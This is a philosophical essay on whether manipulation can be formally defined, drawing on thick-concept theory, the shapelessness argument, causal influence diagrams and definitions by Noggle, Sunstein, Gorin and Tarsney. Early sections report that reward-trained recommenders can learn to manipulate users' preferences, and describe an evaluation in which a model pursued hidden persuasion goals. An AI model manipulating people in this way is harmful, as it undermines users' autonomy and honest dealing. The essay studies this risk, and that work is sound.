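# Can manipulation be formally defined? Shapelessness, causal definitions and learned classifiers

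## Thick concepts, definitions and causal diagrams: what the question asks

Manipulation, between people, is a way of getting someone to believe, feel or do something, and the word covers a wide range of conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans but has failed to persuade her with reasons and is unwilling to use force. He could nag her, exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, make her feel guilty, threaten to withdraw his friendship, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his. People call all of these manipulation, though some would dispute one or another. Philosophers have proposed definitions since at least the late 1970s without settling on one, and according to the encyclopedia's March 2026 revision, the field still lacks a well-supported theory of manipulation.

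AI researchers have taken up the problem because chatbots and recommender systems constantly influence people, and the developers of these systems want to know how much of that influence is manipulation. The most useful answer would be a formal definition that states exactly which acts count as manipulation, in terms that a person or a program could apply without first judging whether an act was objectionable.

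Writers usually start by distinguishing manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion. In rational persuasion, one person gives another honest reasons and evidence and lets her make up her own mind. In coercion, one person makes another comply by removing her other options or making them unbearable. An early discussion by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a doctor who wants a patient to take a drug. She could convince him or compel him. She could also let him see that she will be upset if he refuses, and he might go along because he is intimidated, even though he is unconvinced. Faden and her co-authors count this last case, which falls between persuasion and coercion, as manipulation.

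These contrasts narrow down what counts as manipulation but do not define it, because plenty of influence that is neither argument nor force still seems innocent. A candidate who wears a good suit to an interview hopes to make a good impression, even though the suit gives the employer little reason to form one. Few people would call that manipulation. A harder case is a cafeteria manager who puts the fruit at eye level, and philosophers disagree about whether this is manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion and raises the problem of how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

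### Why developers need a definition, or a substitute for one

Developers first need a definition of manipulation when they train AI systems. Many systems learn by trial and error to do whatever earns the most reward, and manipulation can earn reward. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) give the example of a recommender system that does well by making its users' preferences more predictable instead of catering to the tastes they have. To penalise manipulation, a developer would need a rule for when the penalty applies. Rewarding the system for leaving users with good preferences is no easier, because someone would have to specify which preferences are good. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and deliberate action can easily damage it. Their example is a person's political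 beliefs.

Testing raises a similar difficulty. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. Participants stated a belief about public policy, finance or health on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it with the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, which had a hidden goal, while others read information cards that favoured one side. In one condition the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative techniques; in another they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. They measured how often the model used manipulative cues and how far participants changed their beliefs or behaviour.

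The second measurement, how much people changed, requires no concept of manipulation. It records a change of mind whether a trick or a good argument produced it, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive" efficacy. The first measurement, the frequency of manipulative cues, requires such a concept at every step because somebody has to decide what counts as a cue. The second can't replace the first, because the frequency of cues did not consistently predict how much people changed. *CogManip* (2026), a test of language models in multi-turn conversations, relies on a definition even more explicitly. It starts with a definition of manipulative behaviour and uses it to arrive at 15 strategies, including false authority, false pressure and feigned weakness. If the definition omits a way of manipulating people, the list of strategies probably will too.

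Finally, auditors and regulators need a standard that they and the company can both apply, but existing standards differ. As Akbulut and colleagues describe it, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Their own framework counts a manipulative attempt as a harm in itself, whatever its outcome. The same conversation could fail the company's test without breaching Article 5. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) found the available notions either too vague to implement or hard to carry from one setting to another. They concluded that without an agreed definition and reliable measurements, nobody can rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it.

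### What a definition has to get right

The *extension* of a concept is all the actual and possible cases to which it correctly applies. The extension of "triangle" includes every triangle anyone has drawn or could draw. A definition is *extensionally adequate* when it covers every case in the concept's extension and no others.

A definition can include too much, leave something out, or both. Defining a generous act as giving money to another person includes bribes but leaves out being generous with one's time. Definitions of manipulation have the same problems. "Hidden influence" leaves out nagging, which the target can hardly fail to notice, while "influence that works other than through reasons" includes a candidate impressing people with a good suit. Fixing one problem often makes the other worse, so a critic needs to say which kind of counterexample she has found.

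Writers use "extensionally adequate" in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) applies it to a definition with no actual counterexamples, and calls a definition with no possible counterexamples "intensionally adequate". "The first President of the United States" picks out only George Washington, but someone else might have held the office first, so the phrase passes only the weaker test. A definition of manipulation needs to pass the stronger test, so extensional adequacy here has to cover possible cases too. A deployed assistant will have conversations that nobody has had before, and a rule that fits every recorded conversation could still fail on those.

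Even the stronger test does not require a definition to mean the same thing as the word it defines. "Water" and "H₂O" cover the same stuff in every possible case, yet people understood the word "water" for centuries before anyone knew any chemistry. A definition of manipulation could also sort every case correctly without capturing what speakers have in mind when they use the word, and that would be enough for a developer who only wanted to sort cases.

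An *explication*, as the philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term, is an even less demanding kind of definition. It keeps the central uses of a term and stipulates the rest to suit some purpose. For example, mathematicians define the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. This preserves the one fact they need, that two pairs are identical exactly when their first members match and their second members match. It also makes x a member of a member of the pair, which is not part of the ordinary idea, but mathematicians accept this. Someone could explicate manipulation in the same way and tolerate some odd results in marginal cases. But people would have to agree on the central uses, which is difficult. A definition that did not count guilt trips as manipulation would be of little use to a developer worried about them.

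Manipulation is hard to define formally because the definition can use only *descriptive vocabulary*, terms that people can understand and apply without making an evaluation. "Manipulation is wrongful influence short of coercion" might well be true, but a program cannot apply it until someone supplies a test for "wrongful". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives "square", "gold", "beer" and "unequal in income" as examples of descriptive terms. No neutral test separates such terms from evaluative ones. Following the philosopher Frank Jackson, the entry suggests that the best available substitute may be a long list of words that people would generally place on the "is" side of the line between "is" and "ought".

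Some words on such a list are hard to classify as descriptive or evaluative, and Jackson himself mentions "honest" as one. This matters in practice because working definitions of manipulation rely on such words. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, distinguish manipulation from other persuasion by saying that it subverts "honesty, transparency, and human autonomy". A reader can accept this definition and still wonder whether it removes the evaluation or only moves it into words like "honesty".

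### Thin and thick concepts

Some evaluative concepts describe more than others. Someone who calls an act *wrong* or *good* evaluates it but says almost nothing else about it; the act could be a theft, a broken promise or a gift. Philosophers call such concepts *thin*. *Thick* concepts, such as *cruel* and *generous*, both evaluate an act and partly describe it. A cruel act involves suffering, and a generous one involves giving something of one's own.

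The label "thick" comes from Williams (1985), in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, whose examples are "coward", "lie", "brutality" and "gratitude". He thought that such concepts are both action-guiding and world-guided. They are action-guiding because their application often gives someone a reason to act, though not always a decisive one. For example, the brutality of an act is often a reason not to do it. They are world-guided because the facts control their use. People who have learned the concept can apply it correctly or incorrectly, and can often agree at once about a new case. Williams denied that the most general ethical concepts, such as "right", are world-guided in this way, but a philosopher who believes in objective moral facts will say that the facts control "right" as well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* accordingly records a rival view on which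 thick and thin concepts differ only in degree.

The dispute that matters for definition is over how the descriptive and evaluative sides of a thick concept fit together. On one view, the description alone settles which cases the concept covers, and the evaluation is added afterwards. A neutral term could then have the same extension. On the other view, the evaluation helps to fix which cases belong together, so there may be no such neutral term. Philosophers who take the second view to its conclusion say the concept is *shapeless* with respect to description.

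Manipulation looks like a thick concept. Someone who says that Irving manipulated Tonya is usually criticising him, and is also describing how he influenced her. The fit is imperfect, because saying that a pilot manipulates a plane's controls doesn't criticise her, and some philosophers deny that even manipulating people is generally bad. But if "manipulation" does combine description with evaluation as "cruel" does, then whatever prevents a neutral definition of cruelty may also prevent a neutral definition of manipulation.

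### Ana's savings: a causal influence diagram

Some AI researchers start instead with a model of what causes what. Their main tool is the *causal influence diagram*, which *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines as a graph with three kinds of node. Decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, utility nodes for what the agent is trying to maximise, and structure nodes for everything else in the model. An arrow from one node to another means that the first causally influences the second. The arrows never form a loop, and none leads out of a utility node.

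A small example shows the parts at work. Ana keeps her savings in an account. An automated financial assistant sends her a message about moving them to a different one. The message affects how alarmed she is about her money, her alarm affects whether she switches, and the assistant receives a reward if she does:

message → alarm → switch → reward

The message is the decision node and the reward is the utility node. Ana's alarm and her switching are structure nodes. If the assistant could look up Ana's balance before it wrote to her, the modeller would add a node for the balance and an arrow from it to the message. Everitt and colleagues call an arrow into a decision an information link, because it shows what information the agent has when it chooses.

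The diagram records only which things depend on which. To say how they depend, the modeller attaches a function to every node except the decision:

alarm = f(message, ε₁)

switch = g(alarm, ε₂)

reward = h(switch)

The terms ε₁ and ε₂ stand for whatever the model leaves out, such as Ana's temperament or the morning's news, and each has a probability distribution. Everitt and colleagues call the diagram, functions and probabilities together a structural causal influence model. No function determines the message until the assistant adopts a *policy*, a rule for choosing what to send. A policy is optimal if it gives the highest reward on average.

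This example closely resembles one in *Agent Incentives*, where a system chooses posts to show a user, the posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect how often the user clicks. The published diagram has one more arrow, directly from the posts to the clicks, because people also click on posts that don't change their opinions. In Ana's case, a similar arrow from the message to the switch would represent the effect of plain information, such as a comparison of two interest rates, that affected her decision without alarming her.

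Drawing such a diagram takes judgment. Carroll and colleagues note that the correct nodes for a real training set-up are often ambiguous, and that a person's beliefs and preferences may have no clear boundary between them. The four-node version of Ana's case also doesn't represent whether her alarm is warranted. Her bank might be about to fail, or the assistant might have made the danger up, and a modeller would have to add something to the diagram to distinguish the two. Even so, *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) cites work that uses models of this family to define honesty, deception and manipulation in AI systems.

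### The question and four answers

A developer might also try to do without a written rule by using a *learned classifier*, a model fitted to examples that people have labelled, such as a few thousand messages marked "manipulative" or "not manipulative". Given a new message, the classifier outputs a verdict or a probability, and nobody has to state the principle it sorts by.

The question is whether any definition in descriptive terms covers all and only the acts that count as manipulation, and what a developer should use if none does. One answer is that no such definition exists, because manipulative acts have nothing in common that descriptive terms can express. A second is that guilt trips, lies and nagging, though varied, share a core that a careful enough definition can state. A third is that the definition can come from the causal structure of a situation, meaning what the agent's choice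 affects and how its reward depends on those effects. A fourth is that people recognise manipulation more reliably than they can define it, so an AI system has to learn the concept from their judgments.

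## The case that manipulation has no descriptive pattern

Philosophers developed the argument for shapelessness with concepts like cruelty and kindness in mind. It goes back to a 1981 paper in which John McDowell argued against R. M. Hare and J. L. Mackie, who both thought that values are not really features of the world. *Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts, 2011) explains that McDowell took this view to commit them to splitting every value judgment into two parts. On this account, someone who calls an act cruel detects a neutral feature of it and takes up an attitude to that feature. Every evaluative word would then need a corresponding neutral feature. Hare and Mackie both accepted such features, but only Hare thought they were part of the words' meanings. McDowell doubted that there had to be such features.

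A formal definition of manipulation would have to state the neutral feature that corresponds to the word "manipulative". If McDowell's doubt is justified, there may be no such feature.

### The argument step by step

Later writers, including Jonathan Dancy, Margaret Little and Roberts, have restated and extended the argument. One of the most detailed treatments is by Kirchin (2017), in *Thick Evaluation*, which reworks an article he published in 2010. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

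1. People do not apply a word like "kind" at random. Something unites the acts that they correctly call kind.
2. Two acts cannot differ in kindness unless they also differ in some descriptive respect. Philosophers call this principle *supervenience*.
3. Supervenience guarantees at most a list of descriptions of kind acts, which may never end. It does not guarantee that those descriptions have anything in common.
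4. An outsider who had the list so far, but did not share the concern that people express by calling acts kind, could not reliably continue it to new cases.
5. The best explanation is that there is no descriptive pattern for her to find. What unites the acts is simply that they are kind.

The step from supervenience to a mere list is the least obvious. Let D(x) be a complete description of an act x, and K(x) the correct verdict on whether it is kind. Supervenience is the principle that if D(x) = D(y), then K(x) = K(y). The verdict depends entirely on the description, but it could do so in any way. Suppose someone tossed a coin once for each possible complete description and wrote "kind" beside it for heads and "not kind" for tails. Two acts with the same description would always get the same verdict, so supervenience would hold, but the "kind" acts would have nothing in common. Nobody thinks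 kindness works like this, but the example shows that supervenience is compatible with there being no pattern, which is all McDowell needed from it.

Kirchin objects that a list of the combinations of features that make acts kind is not an analysis of kindness if nobody can complete it. On such a list, an act would be kind if it had features a, b and c, or features b, c and d, or features e, f and g, and so on. He also points out that the argument requires infinitely many *ways* of being kind, not just infinitely many kind acts. There are infinitely many triangles, but they are all triangles in the same way. If there were only 20,005 ways of being kind, someone could list them all.

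### Cruelty and chocolate

Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* (2014) quotes Little's examples of cruelty, which are kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party. A spinal tap also causes pain, but it isn't cruel. Little claims that nobody can say what the cruel acts have in common, and why the spinal tap is different, without using the concept of cruelty.

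We could try to define cruelty without evaluative words. Cruel acts cause suffering, but so does a spinal tap. Requiring the agent to *intend* the suffering excludes the spinal tap, since the doctor would avoid the pain if possible, but it also excludes the forgotten invitation. "Suffering that the agent doesn't care about" includes the invitation, but it also includes a necessary spinal tap performed by a bored doctor who doesn't care about the patient's pain. We could make an exception for suffering that does the victim good, but "good" is an evaluative word. If we replace it with "improves the victim's health", we also exclude a coach who mocks a boy until he loses weight. These failures don't prove that no better clause exists, but they show why Little is pessimistic.

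In Kirchin's main example, the value of a single act changes as he adds facts. A young child badly wants some chocolate, and an adult refuses to share it, which might be cruel. If the adult refuses because the child's teeth might rot, the refusal can be kind. But if someone has just hurt the child's feelings and she needs comforting, sharing the chocolate may be kinder, despite the risk to her teeth. Kirchin suggests further complications, such as that it might be the child's birthday or that the chocolate might remind her of a relative she hardly ever sees.

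Each new fact can reverse the verdict while all earlier facts remain true. Someone who wrote the rule "refusing chocolate to a child who wants it is unkind" would have to add an exception for protecting the child's teeth, and then an exception to that exception. Kirchin suggests that this might go on indefinitely, so that the concept of kindness *outruns* any description of the acts people have called kind so far. Such a description would not tell someone who lacked the concept how to classify new acts.

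Reversals alone don't show that kindness has no descriptive pattern. If you add coins to a pile one at a time, the total keeps alternating between odd and even, yet an even number can be defined in one line. Kindness lacks a descriptive pattern only if new facts keep mattering in ways that no rule stated in advance would cover.

### The outsider

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the thought experiment with the word "chaste". An outsider who doesn't understand a community's sexual mores tries to predict what its members will call chaste. If the word went with some neutral property, she could notice that they apply it to all and only the things with that property, and then apply it correctly herself without understanding the mores. Many philosophers find this implausible. Williams thought that an anthropologist need not accept the community's values but must at least grasp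 them in imagination. Dancy similarly held that when a concept gets its point from a human interest, one has to engage with that interest to know what the concept covers.

Kirchin allows the outsider only to follow an insider around and note the descriptive features of whatever he calls kind. She can't imagine herself in his place or draw on similar concepts of her own, because she would then be turning into an insider. Kirchin thinks that under these rules she could produce the correct list only by extraordinary luck.

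But the outsider's failure may be due largely to the rules. Kirchin suggests at one point that she would not notice that some features come up more often than others, or at least could not explain why this mattered. If she can't notice which features recur, she can't look for patterns in the ordinary way, so her failure is little evidence about kindness. If she can notice, it is much less clear that she would fail. An opponent might add that children learn the word "kind" from a limited number of examples, which is hard to explain if the examples have nothing in common.

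### The meaning of the word and the cases it covers

Väyrynen distinguishes two conclusions that people might draw if the outsider does fail. The weak reading of shapelessness is that the *meaning* of an evaluative word contains no descriptive pattern, so nobody can find one just by understanding the word. The strong reading, which is the only one that threatens a formal definition, is that no descriptive pattern unites the things the word applies to, whether or not the pattern is part of the meaning.

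A hedonist about value, for example, believes that all and only pleasant things are good in themselves, but she doesn't have to believe that "good" means "pleasant". She may think people discovered the connection by reflecting on what is worth having. If she is right, the weak reading is true of "good" and the strong reading is false.

Roberts describes a similar possibility for "tactful". Perhaps the word means, roughly, that an act is good because of certain features to do with concern for other people's feelings, without specifying which features. There might still be a fixed set of features that makes an act tactful every time, but an outsider would find it very hard to detect unless she shared the insiders' evaluations. Her failure to find a pattern is therefore not good evidence for the strong reading, because we would expect her to fail even if the pattern existed.

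If the weak reading is true, a developer could still use a definition that sorts cases correctly. Someone would first have to discover it by studying cases or by moral argument, just as people had to discover that water is H₂O. If the strong reading is true, no amount of study will produce such a definition.

Even the strong reading leaves room for a partial description. Roberts allows that tactful acts may all have something to do with other people's feelings, although they vary a great deal. Someone can be tactful by slipping out of a conversation, by staying and drawing attention to herself, or even by rudely interrupting someone about to make a blunder. Similarly, a descriptive test might rule out conduct that couldn't be manipulative, such as talking to oneself in an empty room, without settling the cases that developers worry about.

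Splitting manipulation into a descriptive part and an evaluative part wouldn't help much either. Roberts discusses an example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn, in which people who despise fatness use "fat" with a sneer but make an exception for the singer Luciano Pavarotti because they admire him. They sneer only at fat people, but fatness alone doesn't determine whom they sneer at. Manipulation might similarly consist of influence plus wrongness, but if wrongness has no descriptive pattern, a program still can't apply the definition. Kirchin thinks the chocolate example works equally well for "good" and "kind", so he would expect the same difficulty with "wrong".

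### How much the argument establishes

Complexity does not establish the strong reading, that there is no pattern at all. Väyrynen points out that shapelessness is a claim about which patterns exist, and a pattern too complicated for anyone to state or think about is still a pattern. The difference between a very complicated pattern and no pattern matters in practice, because a computer can store a rule far longer than any person could write.

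The gap between "is" and "ought" doesn't establish shapelessness either. Many philosophers believe that purely descriptive premises never entail an evaluative conclusion, but this is compatible with all good things sharing some descriptive property. G. E. Moore, who denied that goodness was identical to any natural property, allowed that possibility.

A lack of similarity at one level of description also doesn't show that there is none at another. Kirchin notes that people who use the argument rarely say whether they mean limb movements, intentions or the behaviour of subatomic particles. A guilt trip and a lie may have no words in common, but the speakers' intentions might be similar in a way that a descriptive definition could state.

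McDowell claimed only to be removing a prejudice against the strong reading. Roberts says that nothing in her discussion establishes shapelessness, though she adds that nobody has a conclusive argument against it. Kirchin goes further and says the usual argument for shapelessness begs the question. He thinks the only reason to believe there are infinitely many ways of being kind is the chocolate example and others like it, and we will expect such examples to continue forever only if we already doubt that a description can capture kindness. Someone impressed by how often scientists have found order in apparently unrelated phenomena could just as easily expect the examples to run out.

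Kirchin concludes that evaluative concepts could be shapeless, but that we will never know whether they are. He thinks our inability to know counts somewhat against the idea that people follow a descriptive pattern when they call acts kind. If they did, they could never be sure they had found the right one, yet most of us are fairly confident in our use of the word. He recognises that an opponent can reply that people often follow patterns they can't state, as native speakers do with grammar, and he accepts that his argument is not decisive.

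Väyrynen reads the 2010 version as claiming that the evaluative is shapeless for all we know, and he replies that, for all we know, it may not be. He also argues that many non-evaluative concepts could be shapeless in the same way. The claim that the evaluative may be shapeless gives a developer no reason to stop looking for a definition, but it does undermine one reason for optimism, the thought that because manipulation depends on the facts, some formula must pick out the relevant ones.

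### A series of flattery cases

The argument applies to manipulation with little change. If two conversations were alike in every descriptive respect, including what each person believed, intended and later did, one couldn't be manipulative unless the other was too. So there is, in principle, a list of complete descriptions of manipulative conversations. The outsider might be an auditor who has all the transcripts and knows everyone's thoughts, but doesn't understand why anyone minds being manipulated. If she couldn't extend the list to new conversations, a defender of shapelessness would say this is because manipulative conversations have no descriptive pattern.

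Flattery is a test case. Nora is due to present to a client on Saturday and wants her colleague Sam to do it instead. She tells him he is a wonderful speaker, then asks him to take her place. Each row of the table adds a fact to those above it.

| Added fact | Plausible verdict |
|---|---|
| Nora has never heard Sam speak. | Manipulative |
| She is passing on what three of his clients told her. | Not manipulative |
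| She kept their praise to herself for a month, until Sam's manager criticised him in front of the team and she knew he would agree to almost anything for a compliment. | Manipulative |
| Sam had told her that he wanted to give more presentations but always lost his nerve, and had asked her to pick a moment when he would say yes. | Not manipulative |
| Nora has learned that the client will use the meeting to complain about her work, and she hasn't mentioned this to Sam. | Manipulative |
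| Sam has already heard about the complaint from someone else, and Nora knows that he has. | Not manipulative |

Readers may disagree about a row or two, but the verdicts are plausible, and they rule out several simple definitions. Manipulation can't just be unfounded praise, because the praise in the third row is well founded. It can't just be approaching someone at a weak moment, because in the fourth row Sam asked Nora to do that.

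Yet one test fits all six rows, which is whether Sam would object if he knew everything Nora knows about what she is doing and why. He would object in the first, third and fifth rows but not in the others. The test is descriptive because it concerns how Sam would react, not whether he would be right to object. So the reversals in the table, like those in the pile of coins, look endless but follow a short rule.

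A defender of shapelessness can add facts that make the test give wrong answers. If Sam worships Nora and wouldn't object to anything she did, the test counts even her baseless flattery as innocent. It counts a plain request supported by good reasons as manipulative if Sam is so touchy that he would object to it. Asking whether he could *reasonably* object gives better answers, but "reasonably" looks like an evaluation. Asking whether most people would object keeps the test descriptive, but it could fail in a workplace where most people have grown so used to flattery that they no longer mind it.

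These further cases make the argument more persuasive than the table alone does, because the repair that works best reintroduces an evaluation. But the series is much better evidence against short definitions than against long ones, and it still falls short of what Kirchin's version of the argument requires. Whether Nora manipulates Sam in these examples depends on a handful of considerations, such as whether she had grounds for her praise, what she concealed and what Sam had agreed to. If every other case of flattery depended on some combination of the same considerations, there would be a finite number of ways to manipulate someone by flattery, and a long enough rule could cover them.

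### Do past failures show that no definition can succeed?

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation in almost fifty years. How strongly does this suggest that no definition can succeed?

The answer depends on how likely they were to fail anyway. Let *s* be the probability someone gave to the strong reading before considering the record, and let *f* be the probability that philosophers would have failed so far even if a correct definition existed. If the strong reading is true, they were certain to fail. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the strong reading given their failure is

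s / (s + (1 − s)f)

Suppose someone starts undecided, with *s* at 0.5. If she thinks philosophers would very probably have failed anyway, and sets *f* at 0.9, their record raises the probability only to about 0.53. If she thinks they would probably have succeeded by now, and sets *f* at 0.2, it rises to about 0.83.

There are good reasons to set *f* high. Väyrynen mentions the notorious difficulty of defining even "horse" and "red", so definitions often fail even for terms that aren't evaluative. Kirchin observes that philosophers who hope to analyse evaluative concepts usually expect to need only a few clauses, and the failure of short definitions is only weak evidence that a very long one would fail. Finally, a definition may fail because it doesn't capture what people mean by "manipulation", and that kind of failure is no evidence against a rule that only has to sort cases correctly.

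Kirchin also suggests that if added facts keep reversing the verdict in one kind of case after another, the burden of proof may fall on those who believe that a pattern exists. He thinks this may be the best way to express the force of the chocolate example, though he doubts that it will persuade opponents. Placing the burden there is a reasonable policy for a developer, who should want anyone proposing a definition to test it on unfamiliar cases before a company relies on it. But assigning the burden of proof doesn't make it more likely that no pattern exists.

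The way definitions fail is better evidence about whether manipulation is shapeless than the number of failures. If philosophers can answer counterexamples by adding descriptive clauses, and each new version handles more cases than the last, they may be getting closer to a definition. If manipulation is shapeless, we should expect their repairs to work only when they add evaluative words like "reasonable" or "legitimate".

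## The case that all manipulation shares a definable core

A disc brake, a parachute behind a racing car and a boot dragging along the road have hardly any physical features in common, but they are all brakes because they slow something down. Lies, guilt trips and nagging might similarly all be forms of manipulation because of what they do to the person on the receiving end. Many philosophers who have tried to define manipulation take this approach, usually suggesting that a manipulator interferes with how someone makes up her mind.

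### Bypassing or subverting reason

In 1974 the philosopher Lawrence Stern described manipulation as "subverting or by-passing another person's rational or moral capacities" to get some result. This still seems to be the most popular account, according to *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen 2025). A manipulator *bypasses* someone's reasoning by influencing him without engaging it at all, and *subverts* it by engaging it but making it work badly.

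The definition covers a surprising range of tactics, all of which bypass or impair someone's reasoning. A seller names a high price because he knows it will raise the buyer's offer. A shopkeeper puts a shoddy camera beside the one she wants to sell. A broker overwhelms a client with detail, and a lobbyist presents a correlation as proof of causation.

The difficulty is in defining "bypass". Taken literally, the word covers hypnosis and subliminal advertising, at least as people imagine them, but none of the tactics Irving might use on Tonya, because she keeps deliberating throughout. If it means any influence that doesn't work through reasons, it also covers graphic warnings about smoking and asking a child how she would feel if someone hit her. We could exclude these by counting some emotional appeals as reasoning, but deciding which ones is close to the question we started with, as the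 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

Even "subvert" leaves out some apparent cases of manipulation. Cohen discusses one from the philosopher Moti Gorin. Jacques believes that without God his life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to live. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, gives him the most powerful arguments for atheism he can find. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. James seems to have manipulated him, even though Jacques's reasoning worked as it should.

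Gorin concluded that manipulators deliberately fail to *track reasons*. On his definition, A manipulates B if A deliberately influences B to do something, without coercion, and at least one of these conditions holds:

1. A believes that B lacks sufficient reason to do it.
2. A believes that B has sufficient reason, but that isn't what motivates A.
3. B's sufficient reason does motivate A, but A gets B to act for some other reason.
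4. A uses a method, such as background music, that doesn't reliably track reasons.

This explains what James does wrong, since he cares about the inheritance and not about any reason Jacques might have. But the fourth condition also makes a friendly pat on the shoulder manipulative. Cohen thinks the definition also leaves out some cases. In one, Michael gives Rachel excellent career advice because it is excellent. He knows she compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he speaks in a flat voice to hide his own plan to follow the same advice. Cohen calls this manipulative, but this verdict is less secure than the one about James, since many people would say Michael was being tactful.

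In *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, Bělohrad (2019) argues that manipulation always involves deception about the manipulator's intentions. This account would also cover James, if Jacques thinks his cousin is discussing theology in good faith. It doesn't obviously cover a teenager who nags her parents for a new phone, because her parents know what she wants.

### Sunstein's threshold

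The legal scholar Cass Sunstein treats manipulation as a matter of degree. In a 2016 paper that Cohen quotes, he suggests that influence is manipulative insofar as it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's ability to reflect and deliberate. The word "sufficiently" allows for harmless influence that doesn't work through reasons, such as a job candidate's good suit, which doesn't stop an employer from asking questions and reading references.

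Sunstein, in *Manipulation* (2025), describes a hotel that advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" without mentioning another $90 a night in fees. Suppose the hotel disclosed the fees on the booking page, at the check-in desk, or only on the final bill. Guests have less chance to reflect the later they learn about the fees, but the definition doesn't settle how early is early enough. Sunstein thinks it is appropriate to leave this open.

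Open pressure is harder for him to accommodate. Someone whose friend has nagged her for an hour has had plenty of time to reflect on the request. A defender could say that she was too worn out to reflect properly, but some people give in to nagging with a clear head.

Sunstein doubts that a single definition will cover everything. He offers two quite different accounts in his 2025 book and accepts that there are others. He also proposes a legal right against manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks an approximate definition is good enough for that purpose if it picks out the forms that governments should regulate. This is a reason to think that partial definitions are useful, but not that manipulation has one core.

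### Noggle's mistake account

The most ambitious attempt to state a single core is the philosopher Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996), which starts from the idea that beliefs, desires and emotions are all subject to norms or ideals. On this account, a manipulator tries to make someone's mental states fall short of those ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Deception is then one kind of manipulation among several. Iago, for example, gives Othello false beliefs, but also suspicions and emotions that the facts don't warrant.

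This account deals well with influence that doesn't work through argument. A film of a car crash might make a driver take texting at the wheel as seriously as it deserves. The film acts on her emotions, but it improves her grasp of the facts, so the people who show it to her aren't manipulating her. If a railway company showed her a film of a plane crash to make her terrified of a safe airline, it would make her judgment worse. In a 2018 paper, Noggle suggested asking whether the influencer is trying to improve the other person's judgment or make it worse.

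Pressure is hard to fit into a single definition of manipulation, because someone who gives in to nagging may have no false beliefs or unsuitable emotions. In 2020 Noggle proposed that manipulative pressure works by getting people to act *akratically*, or against their own judgment of what is best. Noggle's *Manipulation* (2025) therefore defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into someone's mental states or processes. The mistake can be a faulty belief, a faulty emotion or an akratic choice.

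Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose Tonya values a Sunday at home at 10 and a Sunday helping Irving move house at 6. Irving makes it clear that he will sulk if she refuses. The sulking would take 2 off the value of staying at home, which leaves 8, so by her own lights she should still refuse. If she gives in because she can't face an argument, she makes a mistake. In general, if *c* is the cost that the pressure adds to refusing, giving in is a mistake when

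value of refusing − *c* > value of agreeing

Irving could instead have paid Tonya enough to make helping him her best option, or threatened her with something so bad that refusing would be foolish. On Noggle's account, neither would be manipulative pressure, because she would be right to agree.

Under the formula, mild sulking could be manipulative when severe sulking was not, unless we were prepared to call severe sulking coercion. If Irving's sulking were bad enough to lower the value of staying at home by 5, staying would be worth only 5 to Tonya and she would be right to give in. But people usually still call emotional blackmail manipulation when the threat gets worse.

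### Tarsney's proposal for generative AI

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024), the philosopher Christian Tarsney argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than people ordinarily apply to each other. He calls a statement manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, which are better for choosing than their actual conditions. Suppose a chatbot talks Mia into buying a long warranty for a cheap kettle. The test is whether she would still endorse buying it if she knew how rarely kettles break and had an evening to think about it.

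We can apply this test without knowing what the chatbot intended, which is useful because philosophers disagree about whether a system without human intentions can manipulate anyone. But honest errors can then count as manipulation. If a chatbot gives Mia the wrong time for her train, it may lead her away from the choice she would have endorsed, but we would normally call that a mistake. Tarsney can accept this result more easily than Noggle could, because he is proposing a stricter standard for AI, which need not match how people use the word about each other.

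The test also misses manipulation that leads people to choices they would endorse. If the chatbot terrified Mia with invented stories until she got a vaccination she would have endorsed anyway, the test wouldn't count that as manipulation. A developer who used this definition would need a separate rule against getting people to make good choices by bad means.

### Cohen's counterexamples

Cohen doubts that any definition of this kind can succeed, and he argues that manipulation is a cluster concept. Four of his cases are especially hard for the definitions to handle. His criticisms of Noggle cover the papers published from 1996 to 2020, so a defender can also draw on the 2025 definition.

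Cohen uses *dressing for an interview* against the view that bypassing reason is enough for manipulation, since the candidate's good suit bypasses reason harmlessly. He also uses cases like this against Noggle, because the employer's good impression isn't rationally warranted. A defender of Noggle can reply that this depends on what the employer concludes. A suit is reasonable evidence that the candidate knows what the occasion calls for and has made an effort, but the employer would be mistaken to conclude that he must be good at accounting. A candidate who knew he couldn't do the job and relied on that mistake could fairly be called manipulative. This reply largely succeeds, because interviewers know that everyone dresses up and most are unlikely to be misled.

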